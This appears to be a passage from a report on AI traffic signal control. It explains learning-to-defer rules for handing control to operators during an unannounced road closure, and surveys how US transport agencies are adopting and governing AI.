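Instead of always asking for approval, software could ask for help only when it is likely to need it. Researchers in machine learning call this learning to defer. The software estimates its own expected loss and the person's in each case, and hands over when

L_A(x) > L_H(x) + c

Here x is the information the algorithm has, L_A(x) is the expected loss if the algorithm decides, L_H(x) is the expected loss if the person decides, and c is the loss from interrupting the person.

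For example, suppose that on a closed street the controller loses 44 vehicle-hours compared with an operator. On an open street, an operator who retimes the signals loses 3 compared with the controller. If an interruption costs 1, the controller should hand over when

44p > 3 × (1 − p) + 1

which means when p, the probability of a closure, is above about 0.09. This is a low threshold, because an unnecessary question costs much less than a missed closure.

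The rule works well if the software can estimate p. With an unannounced closure, it may fail in two ways. In the first, the readings don't distinguish a closed street from a busy one. If closures account for one in 100 of the long eastbound queues in the software's records, the expected loss is 0.44 vehicle-hours if the software keeps control and 3.97 if it hands over, so it keeps control. Keeping control is a good policy for long queues in general, but it is the wrong choice on the morning of the burst.

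The second failure is more serious. A controller that calculates L_A with its own traffic model will use a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour for the closed street. In that model the street is open, so p and the expected loss are both zero however long the real queue becomes. The same error makes both the timings and the estimate of their loss wrong. The proof that GNN-MPC never accepts a change that worsens its plan has the same limitation, because it applies only to the predicted cost.

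A better trigger for handing control to an operator is the gap between the number of vehicles predicted to leave the junction and the number counted. Software could call an operator after two cycles, or 3 minutes, in which the detector loop beyond the junction counted none of the predicted vehicles. A broken loop would sometimes cause the same call, which is acceptable because the fault also needs human attention.

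Checking the quality of the readings is useful but not enough. The 2025 study by Nguyen and colleagues describes a 2024 controller that switches to a simple cyclic plan when its observations are poor. This protects against a failed detector, but it would not help at the burst main, where the readings may be accurate and the saturation flow is wrong.

The rule also has to allow for how busy the operator is, because requests can pile up, as they did for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. A signal controller that hands control to an operator therefore needs a safe way to keep running until somebody responds. At the burst main, it could return to its normal split, under which the northbound queue grows by 260 vehicles an hour instead of 500.

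Operators should be able to take over without waiting for the software to hand over control. In learning to defer, the algorithm determines which decisions go to the operator, but during an unannounced road closure the operator may be the only one with the information needed to determine that.

### What transport agencies use and require

Twenty American transport agencies and national partner organisations met in Sacramento for two days in May 2026 to discuss AI in traffic operations. The *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report*, published in September by the National Operations Center of Excellence, describes how agencies had moved since the previous year from asking whether and why they should use AI to asking how to set it up, pay for it, write contracts for it, govern it and staff it.

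Many agencies were still at an early stage in preparing for AI. NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025) reports on an online meeting in June 2025 with 43 practitioners from 28 agencies. In a poll with 29 responses, only two practitioners reported a finished AI strategy, and 14 reported one in development. Ten reported a published AI policy. Three-quarters of those who answered a question about training said their organisation offered none. The group was small, and the figures have probably changed since.

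Most of the uses that agencies described at that meeting were for detecting problems. Washington State had incident detection in a road tunnel under Seattle and was testing software to detect drivers going the wrong way. Michigan was using AI to find near-misses in camera footage. Washington also had a system that forecast available lorry parking up to six hours ahead, with about 88 per cent accuracy.

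According to NASCIO (2026), an association of state technology chiefs, California's transport department, Caltrans, put two generative AI platforms into service in August and November 2025 to help staff use scattered data to make decisions. The department defined success criteria and risk reviews beforehand. Caltrans also uses AI to control traffic directly. *The heavily congested Calif. highway now controlled by AI* (2026) reports that in May Caltrans switched on adaptive signals along a nine-mile stretch of Highway 68, between Salinas and Monterey. County officials hope the pilot will make planned roundabouts unnecessary.

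Rules on AI vary between states. Louisiana's transportation research centre (LTRC) found that some states require a central authority to approve AI tools, which can discourage small trials. It found no state that prohibited AI, though its policy review covered only the members of a research consortium. An engineer from Iowa told the June meeting that in February 2025 the state had issued a directive against using AI. The US Department of Transportation's office for intelligent transport systems (ITS JPO) publishes checklists that agencies can use to judge whether they are ready for AI, and planned a new version for autumn 2026.

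Michigan's policy comes closest to the question of overrides. Kyle Nelson, who is responsible for information security at the state's transport department, told the 2025 meeting that having a person involved was not enough. NOCoE reports that he wanted experts in the relevant field to review AI output, so that nobody approved it without checking. For a signal plan, the reviewer would be an operator who understands the controller and can find out whether the street is closed. Nelson also warned that a system trained in Michigan might not work as well in Nevada, and called for rigorous testing before use.

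Jim Anderson of the company Beacon told the same meeting that the main difficulty for operations teams was fitting AI into existing ways of working. He gave the example of Georgia's procedures manual, which has more than 600 pages. A new tool that recommends capping a phase does little good if the manual requires a supervisor's signature first.

LTRC expects most agencies to buy AI rather than build it, so their contracts will largely determine what operators can see and change. An agency could require the software to display the capacity it assumes for each approach, let operators correct that figure, and record who made each correction. The agency could also ask each supplier to simulate a street closing at the stop line without notifying the software, and to report how long the software kept giving that street a green light.
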